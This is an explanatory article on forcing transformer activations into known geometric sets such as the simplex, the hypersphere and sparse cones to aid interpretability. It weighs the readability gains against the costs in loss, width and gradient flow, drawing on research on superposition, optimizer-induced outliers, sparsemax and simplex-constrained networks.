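# Constraining transformer activations to a known geometry: what it does for interpretability and what it costs

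## What it means to constrain activations, and how benefit and cost are measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an embedding, a learned vector that depends only on the token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

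The numbers in such vectors are activations. In an ordinary transformer they can take any value, and nobody can tell by looking at them what they represent about the text. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, usually work on this problem after training. For instance, they may use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a long list. A smaller group changes the model itself, forcing its activations into a set whose geometry is known in advance, in the hope that a vector's position in that set will show what it represents.

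### Features that share space

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. If feature 1 is present at strength x₁ and feature 2 at strength x₂, the activation vector is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the features' directions.

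A two-dimensional vector can hold more than two features. Three fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane, as with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two wrong readings are interference, but both are negative, so a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) removes them and leaves the exact answer. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right two features at half strength. When all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

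Storing more features than there are dimensions, called superposition, helps when features are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks trained on synthetic data. When features were dense, the networks stored one per dimension and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, arranged as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. In the triangle, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension. The team cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

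In the example, the first coordinate changes when any of the three features appears, so its value alone doesn't identify which features are present. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things in this way is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic.

### Axes that should not matter

The coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything, even without superposition. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R, so that each stream vector h becomes Rh, and multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse rotation. A block that computed Wh now computes WR⁻¹Rh, which equals Wh, so the model's outputs stay the same even though the stream's coordinates have changed. (Normalization, discussed below, is a small exception in some models.) This argument fails inside a feed-forward block because a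 ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating before it is not equivalent to rotating after it. The block's inner coordinates are called a privileged basis because the architecture singles them out, and it at least makes sense to ask what each one stands for.

Trained models do not fit the theory. Tim Dettmers had found stream coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 stream dimensions, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates. The team measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the entries of a stream vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis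 of 3. The measured values were far higher, but they fell almost exactly to 3 when the team applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

They then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing the model's normalization with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against rounding error as the cause. They also trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned as well as the original, and the heavy tails disappeared from the stream. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), which rescales the update to each weight separately. The team only provisionally identified Adam as the cause and allowed that some unidentified mechanism might be involved.

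Later evidence mostly supports them. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under plain gradient descent with momentum, though Adam reached the same loss in about one-sixteenth as many steps. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains the difference mathematically. Adam squares gradients entry by entry, which does not commute with rotation. Singh started pairs of transformers that were identical up to a rotation inside their attention heads. Each pair stayed identical up to that rotation under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

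Adam is not the only cause of the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that switching to Muon, an optimizer without per-entry rescaling, did not remove them by itself. They also had to replace the separate scale that normalization learns for each coordinate with a single one, and add a learned projection next to the embeddings. With all three changes, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for the Adam version. *MUON+* (2026) reports that production systems such as Kimi and GLM now use Muon, so the outlier pattern may differ between current models.

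An axis can stand out without having an interpretable meaning. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, and they suspect the optimizer is the cause. Their modified version of Adam removed the outliers without hurting performance. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that learned features align with the outlier coordinates, but they give no figures. On present evidence, ordinary training produces special axes in the residual stream, but there is little reason to think anyone can interpret them.

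### Three sets to confine a vector to

Most of the designs that try to do better use one of three sets, all of which are easy to picture in three dimensions.

| Set | Rule for (x, y, z) | Shape | Example point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | no negative entries; the entries sum to 1 | flat triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
| Hypersphere | x² + y² + z² = 1 | surface of a ball | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
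| Sparse non-negative cone, at most two active entries | no negative entries; at least one entry is 0 | three flat walls that meet in a corner | (0, 1.7, 0.4) |

Some designs instead allow only sums of a few vectors from a learned list.

Any rotation maps a sphere onto itself, so the rotation argument still applies when the stream is confined to a sphere, and no coordinate has a special role. The simplex and the cone are tied to the axes, and most rotations would move some of their points outside, a difference that matters for readability.

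Banning negative entries also makes superposition harder. The triangle of features above worked because the interference was negative, so a ReLU could remove it. Two vectors without negative entries never have a negative dot product. If three features share the non-negative quarter of the plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), activating the third gives a false reading of 0.71 on both of the others. A model can subtract a threshold to suppress small errors, but suppressing errors this large would also remove much of the signal. The constraint is attractive because it discourages superposition, but that is probably also the source of its drawback, since features that don't share dimensions need more of them.

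Addition in the residual stream creates another difficulty, because the sum of two points in one of these sets can fall outside it. The entries of a simplex point sum to 1, so adding two such points gives a vector whose entries sum to 2. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3) each have two active entries, but their sum has three. Keeping the stream itself in the set therefore requires replacing the addition or correcting the result after every layer.

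### How strictly, and where

A hard constraint holds exactly every time the model processes an input. For example, dividing a vector by its length puts it on the unit sphere, and TopK keeps a vector's K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss, such as a multiple of (length − 1)². Activations can still violate a soft constraint where doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty, and nothing enforces it after training. Soft constraints disturb training less, but anyone interpreting the activations has to check how closely they satisfy the constraint.

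Researchers also constrain different parts of the network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) apply TopK to the neurons inside each feed-forward block, so that at most 8 of 8,192 fire for any token, and leave the stream unconstrained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrain the weights, the learned numbers in the matrices. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limit how many nonzero values each block reads from and writes to the stream, but they don't constrain the stream itself. Results from one location may not hold at another, because even a readable feed-forward neuron writes its output into a stream that may be as hard to interpret as before.

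Ordinary transformers already have a step that resembles a sphere constraint. Before each block reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector. RMSNorm divides it by the root mean square of its entries, and LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean. Both then usually multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. Before that scaling, RMSNorm turns the stream vector (2, −1, 2), which has length 3, into roughly (1.15, −0.58, 1.15), which has length √3, and it would give any other input that same length. But this step usually changes only the copy that the block reads. The stream itself is still (2, −1, 2), the block adds its output to that, and the stream's length can grow from layer to layer.

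### Measuring readability

Readability has no agreed unit, and the available measures test different things.

The AutoInterp score measures how well a short description captures what a neuron does. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, the language model GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly. Using only that description, the model then classifies 20 new examples, half of which activate the neuron, as active or silent. The score is the share it classifies correctly, averaged over 100 random neurons. Guessing yields 0.5.

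Circuit size measures how many parts of the model a behaviour needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. For each task they removed parts of the model, freezing each removed part at its average activation, until they had the smallest circuit that still performed the task to a set standard, and then counted its connections. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they also checked three circuits by hand, which took about a researcher-day each. Korznikov and colleagues count neurons instead, and set the removed ones to zero. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons keep 95 percent of the probability that the full model gives to "eat". Deleting those 11 from the full model still leaves 20 percent of that probability, so something outside the circuit also contributes.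 The two teams' circuit sizes can't be compared directly because they count different things and remove them differently.

Steering tests an interpretation causally by changing an activation and checking whether the output shifts as the interpretation predicts. When Korznikov and colleagues drove a hunger-related neuron in the same circuit strongly negative, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell, and those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" rose. This is a single case, and the architecture gives no general guarantee that such edits will have the predicted effect. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the stream is a sum, but later blocks respond non-linearly to any change in it, so the effects of steering have to be tested.

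Selectivity measures how far a unit responds to only one kind of input. For example, the score in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) is higher when the images that activate a unit form a coherent group. A unit can have a high selectivity score and still have no effect on the model's output.

### Measuring cost

Loss is the most direct measure of cost. It is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. The main Sparse Transformer has a loss of 1.466, or a perplexity of about 4.3, on very simple children's stories. Losses and perplexities are comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Task accuracy has to be compared with the score for guessing, which is 50 percent on a two-choice task. If a constrained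 and an unconstrained model both score 52 percent, we can't tell from the tie how the constraint affects accuracy, because neither model can do the task.

Constraints also have drawbacks that the loss doesn't measure. A constrained model may need more width (more dimensions or neurons) or more compute. Gao and colleagues say their sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run. Constraints can also disrupt training. When Park and colleagues tried normalization without a learned scale, one fixed setting badly slowed early learning and another made training unstable later on. With TopK, some neurons die, which means they almost never fire. In the main Sparse Transformer, 3.5 percent of neurons were dead, compared with 22.9 percent in a version twice as wide.

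A readability score is weak evidence on its own that a constraint helped, because readability and loss tend to rise together. A constraint that damages a model might make it look more readable simply because a weak model tracks fewer and cruder properties of the text. Researchers can control for this with a loss-matched baseline, an unconstrained model sized to reach the same loss. Gao and colleagues compared models of similar loss and found circuits roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse ones. When they increased sparsity at a fixed model size, the circuits shrank but the loss got worse. Larger models improved this tradeoff between circuit size and loss.

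Korznikov and colleagues compared their constrained model with three baselines. The constrained model scored 0.866 on AutoInterp. The loss-matched baseline scored 0.605, a minimal baseline with only 256 neurons in each feed-forward block scored 0.565, and an unconstrained model as wide as the constrained one scored 0.667. Extra width may therefore help a little by itself, but it explains only a small part of the gap between the constrained and loss-matched models. The constrained model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block, eight times as many as the loss-matched baseline's 1,024, but predicts only equally well.

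## The argument for the simplex

In 2025 the machine-learning researcher Ronak Mehta argued in a blog post, *Interpretable by Design*, that constraining activations to a simplex is a promising way to make models readable. The post is a rough exploration based on geometric arguments, with almost no experiments. Its premise is that an interpretation has to be discrete, replacing a long list of numbers with a short statement. The numbers inside current models have no natural dividing points for this, so Mehta would rather build a model that has them than search for them after training.

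### From unbounded numbers to corners

An ordinary activation has no maximum, so if a coordinate has the value 3.7, we can say that it is above 0 or above some other coordinate, but not whether it is large. If the coordinate has to lie between 0 and 1, endpoints included, then 0.97 is near the top of the range for any input. Such a set is called compact, which for sets of vectors means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. We can then measure how far a value is from each endpoint, and round to the nearer one if we want a discrete reading.

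Researchers can find reference points for unconstrained models too, but they have to measure them. For example, they can run a model on a million texts, record a neuron's highest activation and compare an activation of 3.7 with it. The simplex limits each coordinate to between 0 and 1, even on inputs nobody has tried. It doesn't establish which values are typical, though, so if a coordinate never rises above 0.1 in practice, the endpoint at 1 is little help in judging its values.

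Mehta adds that the restriction doesn't reduce representational power, because a continuous one-to-one function, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps the whole number line onto the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Such a function exists, but a network may still be unable to distinguish the mapped values or compute with them. The logistic function turns 10 into 0.99995 and 20 into 0.999999998, and both round to exactly 1 in the 16-bit number formats common in training. A linear layer can add two ordinary activations in one step, but it can't recover their sum from the mapped values, because inverting the logistic function is a non-linear operation.

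In more than one dimension, the obvious bounded set is a ball. Mehta objects that its boundary, a sphere, is a single connected surface with no distinguished point. He suspects this lack of structure is a large part of why current models are hard to interpret. Common methods limit the lengths of vectors, while initialization and optimizers add preferences for certain axes more or less at random. The evidence on Adam fits his suspicion.

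He wants a set whose boundary has separate pieces, each able to carry its own interpretation. The boundaries of a triangle and a cube are connected, just as a ball's is, but the argument holds if we restate it as a preference for sets with a finite number of extreme points. An extreme point is one that is not a mixture of two other points in the set. A triangle's only extreme points are its three corners. The midpoint of a side, for example, is an equal mixture of two corners. Every point on a ball's surface is extreme, so none of them stands out.

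### Cube, octahedron and triangle

Mehta also wants the set to be convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), regular (its corners are evenly arranged), and describable by linear inequalities alone. Convexity and linearity make it easier to search a set for its best point, but a network computes its activations from its weights rather than searching for them, and the loss is still a non-convex function of those weights. Convexity does guarantee that every vector outside the set has a single nearest point inside it, which one of the methods below requires.

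Three families of shapes meet these requirements:

| Set | Rule | Shape in three dimensions | Corners in n dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | every entry lies between −1 and 1 | cube, 8 corners | 2ⁿ |
| l1 ball | the absolute values of the entries sum to at most 1 | octahedron, 6 corners | 2n |
| Simplex | no negative entries; the entries sum to 1 | triangle, 3 corners | n |

He sets the cube aside because it has too many corners to interpret. With 1,280 dimensions, the width of the model that Anthropic examined for outliers, it has about 10³⁸⁵ corners. But if the entries run from 0 to 1, 1,280 labels are enough to interpret any corner, one for each dimension, because the corner's 0s and 1s show which labels apply. In three dimensions, for example, the corner (1, 1, 0) could mean that the text is in French and that a quotation is open.

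The simplex has no point that unambiguously represents two features being present together. The natural choice is (0.5, 0.5, 0), but that could equally mean the model is undecided between them. A simplex suits alternatives that exclude each other, such as which language a text is in. Many features of language occur together, so this looks like a serious limitation. The cube may deserve more attention than the post gives it, though Mehta leaves it open as a set to study separately.

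A corner of the l1 ball, such as (0, −1, 0), identifies both a dimension and a sign. He finds two faults with the ball. First, we can say little about an interior point except which corner is nearest. Second, zero is not a boundary, so a coordinate at 0 can drift to 0.01 or −0.01, and nothing keeps a sparse vector sparse.

On the simplex, no coordinate can be negative, and the points where a given coordinate is zero form a face that is itself a smaller simplex. With three coordinates, the simplex is a triangle, and the side where the third coordinate is zero runs from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). The point (0.6, 0.4, 0) is on that side, so it mixes the first two things and contains none of the third. With 1,000 coordinates, a point with five non-zero coordinates lies on a face with five corners, and a reader can ignore the other 995 coordinates.

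This helps only if activations end up on or near small faces. Mehta argues that optimization tends to stay on a face once it gets there. For example, if an update rule multiplies the entries and then rescales them, an entry at zero stays at zero. But this argument applies to a vector of weights, which training changes step by step. A model computes new activations for every token, so they have no earlier position to stay at.

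Geometry alone won't bring activations near the corners either. If we pick a point uniformly at random from a simplex with 1,000 corners, its largest entry is about 0.0075 on average. Training has to push activations towards the corners, and the usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values, doesn't help because that sum is always 1. Mehta's alternative, which came from early experiments, is to reward length. The corner (1, 0, 0) has length 1, the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0) has length 0.71, and the centre has length 0.58. This adds a soft constraint to the hard one, and he gives no figures on how well it works.

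### Two ways onto the simplex

A network's layers produce arbitrary vectors, so a simplex model needs a function that maps them onto the simplex. One option is projection, which picks the nearest point on the simplex. Martins and Astudillo (2016) developed this projection for neural networks in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* and called it sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every entry and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining entries sum to 1.

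To project the vector (1.2, 0.8, −0.5) onto the simplex, we sort the entries and test them in order, which shows that two will stay positive. Those two sum to 2, which is 1 more than the simplex allows. Dividing this excess equally between them gives a threshold of 0.5. We subtract the threshold from every entry and set negative results to 0, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

The other option is softmax, which replaces each entry z with eᶻ and divides by the total. It turns the same vector into (0.54, 0.36, 0.10). Because exponentials are always positive, softmax never returns an exact zero, so it can approach but never reach the corners and faces that the argument for the simplex depends on. Projection often lands on a face, and it reaches a corner whenever the largest entry exceeds the next by at least 1. *Proximal Mean-field for Neural Network Quantization* (2018) draws the same contrast for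 network compression, where the vectors on the simplex are parameters.

Projection therefore fits the argument better, but Mehta worries about how much computation it takes. Sorting n numbers takes on the order of n log n steps, the model might have to sort after every operation, and training would have to pass gradients back through the sort. Earlier work largely answers this concern. Martins and Astudillo point to linear-time algorithms, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the running time of one common method as linear in expectation and n log n in the worst case.

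The backward pass needs no sort. It subtracts the average gradient of the surviving entries from each of their gradients and sets the other gradients to zero. In the example above, an incoming gradient of (4, 2, 9) becomes (1, −1, 0). The number of steps depends only on how many entries survive. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) notes the same advantage for its own use of projection, in a network that predicts through a layer of named concepts.

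Some evidence suggests that projection works in practice. Martins and Astudillo tried it in the attention step of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It performed about as well as softmax and concentrated attention more narrowly. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) computes transformer attention with a family of functions that includes both softmax and projection. But attention weights only determine how much information the model takes from each token. Forcing the vectors that hold the information onto a simplex is a much bigger restriction, and these results don't show that a model would still perform well under it.

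The gradient rule also exposes a problem that faster algorithms can't solve. At a corner only one entry is nonzero, so subtracting the average leaves zero and no gradient passes through. With softmax the gradient shrinks gradually. An output s responds to its own input at a rate of s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when s is 0.99. Mehta lists vanishing gradients among the practical drawbacks of softmax. The problem seems more basic than a drawback of softmax, because with either method the gradient vanishes where the activations are easiest to read. In an ordinary transformer the residual connection would carry gradients around such a layer, but plain addition takes the stream off the simplex.

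### Repeated softmax and temperature

Projecting a point that is already on the simplex leaves it where it is. Softmax moves it, and repeated softmax drifts towards the centre, where all entries are equal:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.45 |
| After one softmax | 0.464 | 0.281 | 0.255 | 0.16 |
| After two | 0.378 | 0.315 | 0.307 | 0.06 |

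*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax at least halves the distance between any two vectors, which explains the drift. Softmax leaves the centre unchanged, so each pass at least halves every other point's distance from it. The effect is much worse in high dimensions. Entries on the simplex differ by at most 1, so after one softmax the largest output is at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. With three entries, the corner (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). With 1,000 entries, the entry that was 1 drops to 0.0027.

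The model can counteract this by dividing the inputs by a temperature T before applying softmax. In the standard convention, a lower temperature gives a sharper result. (The post uses the opposite convention, so its high temperatures are low ones here.) At T = 0.2, the starting point in the table moves to (0.88, 0.07, 0.04) and then to (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). The first entry settles at about 0.985, which puts the point close to the corner but not on it.

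Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, worked out when this kind of repeated softmax must converge to a single point. If nothing happens between passes, any temperature above 1/2 leads to the centre from every starting point. Below 1/2, other fixed points can appear, and with two entries they always do. With more entries, the temperature may have to be much lower before they appear. T = 0.2 worked for three entries, but with 1,000 entries, the largest entry of a vector that starts at a corner of the simplex falls from 1 to 0.13 after one pass and to 0.002 after two. A designer therefore has to take the model's width into account when choosing a temperature.

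Real networks also multiply by learned weights between softmaxes, and Wang's result covers this case. A layer brings any two points on the simplex closer together if the most its matrix can stretch the difference between two points, ignoring any shift common to all entries, is less than 2T. Wang studies systems that apply the same matrix every time, but the shrinking happens on each pass, so it also affects a stack of different layers. Unless information can bypass the layers, the differences between inputs fade with depth.

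Large weights or low temperatures can prevent this, but they also make the layer more sensitive near a tie, where a small change in the input can move the output from one corner towards another. Mehta expects some trade-off between sharpness and performance but doesn't estimate its size.

### What a corner stands for

Even a model whose activations always sat at corners might not be readable, because the geometry makes corners easy to recognize but doesn't make them meaningful to a person. Martins and Astudillo show that permuting the inputs of softmax or projection permutes the outputs in the same way. We could therefore swap coordinates 17 and 42 throughout a network, along with the weights attached to them, and it would behave as before. The simplex rules out most rotations, which is an improvement over the sphere, but training still determines what each corner stands for. One corner could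 stand for both French text and prices above 100 dollars. Someone would still have to study examples to find that out, though they would know which n points to study.

Interior points of the simplex are also hard to interpret, which was one of Mehta's objections to the l1 ball. He notes that any point on the simplex is formally a probability distribution over the coordinates. This description is meaningful in a language model's output layer because training compares each entry with the actual next token. Training makes no such comparison in inner layers, so an entry of 0.3 there needn't represent a 30 percent chance of anything.

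In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether interpreting d types of behaviour would mean choosing d in advance and training on a simplex of that size. Mehta called this "roughly right". He thinks of a single layer as a permutation of the corners, with complex behaviour coming from composing many layers. Taken literally, this can't work, because composing permutations only gives another permutation. The complexity would have to come from mixing the corners, which produces interior points, or from non-linear steps between the permutations.

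He suggested starting with hidden vectors that have one dimension per token in the vocabulary, so that each corner of the simplex could stand for one token and every activation would be a mixture of tokens. He added that the corners wouldn't line up with tokens by default, so the model would need a built-in bias towards that arrangement.

This would give the corners names, but it would make the model much larger. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses a vector of 768 numbers for each token it processes. If those vectors had 50,257 entries, a single full matrix mapping one vector to another would hold about 2.5 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the whole model. Tokens also don't match what a model represents very well. The token "bank" has several senses, and no token stands for being inside a quotation.

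With any other width, the model may need more features than it has corners. How many it needs is hard to establish. The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds is not a reliable guide, because the researcher chooses how many it can learn. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also showed that an autoencoder's built-in assumptions limit which concepts it can detect. If there are too few corners, the model has to drop features or place them elsewhere. On a triangle, a fourth feature might go at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and a reader who found that vector couldn't tell whether it meant feature 4 or an equal mixture of features 1 and 2. This is superposition again, and training may well favour it if the features rarely occur together.

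Mehta says that softmax takes more computation than the ReLU and LayerNorm it would replace, and that this and the vanishing gradients could be a significant barrier to testing the idea at scale. He concedes that Anthropic's earlier experiments with softmax inside feed-forward blocks might suggest the approach won't work, though he thinks Anthropic didn't push it far enough. His own group had begun trying another way to map activations onto the simplex, by setting negative entries to zero and rescaling the rest, and had found it hard to put into practice. As of July 2026, Mehta's list of posts contained no follow-up with results, but participants in the same research project later built and trained simplex networks.

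## Networks built on the simplex

Mehta's proposal became a project in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), an online mentorship programme for AI safety. Between February and May 2025, the project team built four kinds of network whose activations stay on the simplex or a scaled copy of it. All four were multilayer perceptrons, which stack feed-forward layers without attention. The team hoped each corner of the simplex would correspond to a relevant feature, so that a reader could treat an activation as a list of feature probabilities.

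The team's short public summary mentions an analysis of training obstacles and interpretability metrics for each variant, but it contains no figures. No accuracy or readability results from the project appear to be public. The obstacles below are therefore derived from the definitions, and the team may have met different ones in practice.

### Layers that take averages

The first variant uses stochastic weight matrices, which have no negative entries and whose columns each sum to 1. Every column is therefore a point on the simplex. Multiplying the matrix by a simplex vector gives a weighted average of the columns, which is also on the simplex. Mehta suggested producing the columns by applying softmax to ordinary weights.

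But averaging brings different inputs closer together. For example, a matrix with columns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) sends the corner (1, 0) to the first column and the corner (0, 1) to the second. The corners are 2 apart in l1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between entries), and their outputs are 1.4 apart. Each further layer with this matrix reduces the distance by 30 percent. After ten layers, the two inputs have become (0.68, 0.32) and (0.65, 0.35).

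For any stochastic matrix W, the contraction coefficient is half the l1 distance between its two most different columns:

c(W) = ½ max over i, j of Σₖ |Wₖᵢ − Wₖⱼ|

The outputs Wx and Wy are at most c(W) times as far apart as the inputs x and y. Two points on the simplex are never more than 2 apart, so c(W) is at most 1, and no stochastic layer can move two inputs further apart. A square matrix preserves every distance only if no two columns have a nonzero entry in the same row, which makes it a permutation, so the layer only relabels the corners of the simplex.

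*Attention on the Simplex*, an online explainer about attention matrices, illustrates the shrinking with a four-by-four matrix that has 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else. The formula gives a coefficient of 0.6, and the outputs fill a smaller copy of the simplex.

The effect would be far stronger at the start of training. If the weights that go into the softmax are initialized randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, all the columns are nearly uniform. The coefficient is then about 0.01, so one layer reduces the distance between two corners from 2 to about 0.02. Gradients shrink in the same way, because only the differences between a gradient's entries matter on the simplex and the layer averages those entries too.

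Mehta also suggested starting the matrices close to the identity, which would help. With 512 dimensions, a diagonal entry of 0.9 requires a weight about 8.4 higher than the others in its column. The coefficient is then 0.9, so twenty such layers preserve about 12 percent of the original distance.

He argued that stochastic matrices lose no expressive power because some matrix takes any given input to any given output, but this holds only for one input at a time. A matrix whose columns all equal the desired output sends every other input there too. A useful network has to separate inputs that start out similar, such as two sentences that differ only in the word "not". Stacking stochastic layers doesn't help, because the product of two stochastic matrices is also stochastic. The network needs a non-linear step that can push points apart.

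### Rescaling after a ReLU

The second variant, rescaled ReLU, has such a step. A layer sets the negative entries of its output to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so (2, 1, −3) becomes (2, 1, 0) and then (0.67, 0.33, 0). Like projection, this produces exact zeros, but it doesn't require sorting. It can also separate similar inputs. Suppose a layer computes the first entry minus the second, and the second minus the first. The input (0.51, 0.49) gives (0.02, −0.02), which rescales to the corner (1, 0), while (0.49, 0.51) ends up at (0, 1).

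The division is undefined when no entry is positive, because the sum is then 0. If each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens in about one in 1,000 vectors with ten dimensions and practically never with 512. Training could make it more common by lowering the biases, the constants a layer adds to its outputs. A single case can ruin a training run, because dividing 0 by 0 gives an invalid number that spreads through the gradients into the weights. Adding a tiny constant to the sum avoids the error, but the layer then outputs all zeros, which is not a point on the simplex, and passes back no gradient that could fix the problem.

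Vectors close to this case also cause trouble. If the entries after the ReLU are (0.001, 0), the result is (1, 0), and if they are (0.001, 0.001), it is (0.5, 0.5). A change of 0.001 in one entry moves the output halfway along the side. The sensitivity is inversely proportional to the sum of the entries, so gradients can become very large when the sum is small.

The output of rescaled ReLU also doesn't depend on the scale of its input. Multiplying (2, 1, −3) by 10 doesn't change the output, whereas the outputs of softmax and projection move towards a corner as their inputs grow. A model that uses rescaled ReLU therefore can't get sharper activations just by scaling up its weights. It has to change the ratios between entries, for example with a bias of −1, which turns (2, 1) into (1, 0).

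The small entries of simplex vectors also cause difficulty. With 512 dimensions, the average entry is 1/512, or about 0.002, and a uniform vector has length 1/√512, or about 0.044. RMSNorm would give the same vector a length of √512, or about 22.6, which is 512 times as long. Ordinary initial weights are scaled for inputs of the larger size. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.044, a uniform simplex vector produces outputs of about 0.002. Adding biases of the same size as the weights, more than 20 times larger than these outputs, would make the result hardly depend on the input.

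Small inputs also slow down the final layer. Because the entries of a simplex vector sum to 1, the layer's score for each token is a weighted average of its weights for that token. To score one token 10 points above another, the two tokens' weights must differ by at least 10 in at least one coordinate. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, reaching a difference of 10 takes about 5,000 steps, even if the two weights move in opposite directions the whole time. If the inputs were 512 times larger, about ten steps could be enough.

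This probably explains the third variant, dimension-rescaled ReLU, which scales by the layer's dimension. The summary doesn't give a formula, but the natural reading is that the entries sum to 512 instead of 1. The average entry would then be 1, and a uniform vector would have the same length as it would after RMSNorm. Scaling makes the simplex larger without changing its shape, and dividing the entries by 512 recovers the proportions.

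In the fourth variant, the scale factor decays exponentially during training, presumably so that the network can start at a scale that makes learning easier and finish on the simplex itself. Going from 512 to 1 takes nine halvings. A rescaled-ReLU layer without biases would give the same output throughout, since halving its input halves both the entries and their sum. With biases, each halving doubles their influence relative to the input. The final layer would also need weights 512 times as large at the end to produce the same scores. The benefit of the decay is unclear, because the scaled simplex is as readable as the original.

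### A transformer in log-ratio coordinates

Small entries can still carry information if the model uses their ratios. The pairs (0.002, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.002) are very close together, but the first entry is twice the second in one pair and half the second in the other. *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry* applies this idea to attention weights, which get smaller as the input gets longer. Under idealized conditions, their relative differences do not disappear.

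The SPAR work later led to a transformer that uses ratios throughout. Its residual stream stays on the simplex, and its layers work with the centred log-ratio transform, which replaces each entry by its logarithm minus the average of all the logarithms:

clr(x)ᵢ = ln xᵢ − (1/d) Σⱼ ln xⱼ

The entries of the result always sum to zero. Attention and feed-forward layers operate on these transformed vectors. The model updates the stream by adding in log space and renormalizing. Statisticians call this Aitchison addition, after John Aitchison, who developed a geometry for data made up of proportions.

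On the simplex, the same update amounts to multiplying two vectors entry by entry and dividing the products by their sum. If the stream is at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a layer's output corresponds to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the products are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.02. They sum to 0.28, so the stream moves to about (0.50, 0.43, 0.07).

| | Point on the simplex | Log-ratio coordinates (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the update | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (1.07, −0.19, −0.88) |
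| Layer output | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (−0.37, 0.73, −0.37) |
| Stream after the update | (0.50, 0.43, 0.07) | (0.70, 0.55, −1.25) |

In the right-hand column, the update is ordinary addition. The stream stays on the simplex, and gradients can still flow around each layer. A layer can leave the stream unchanged by outputting the uniform vector, which is zero in log-ratio coordinates.

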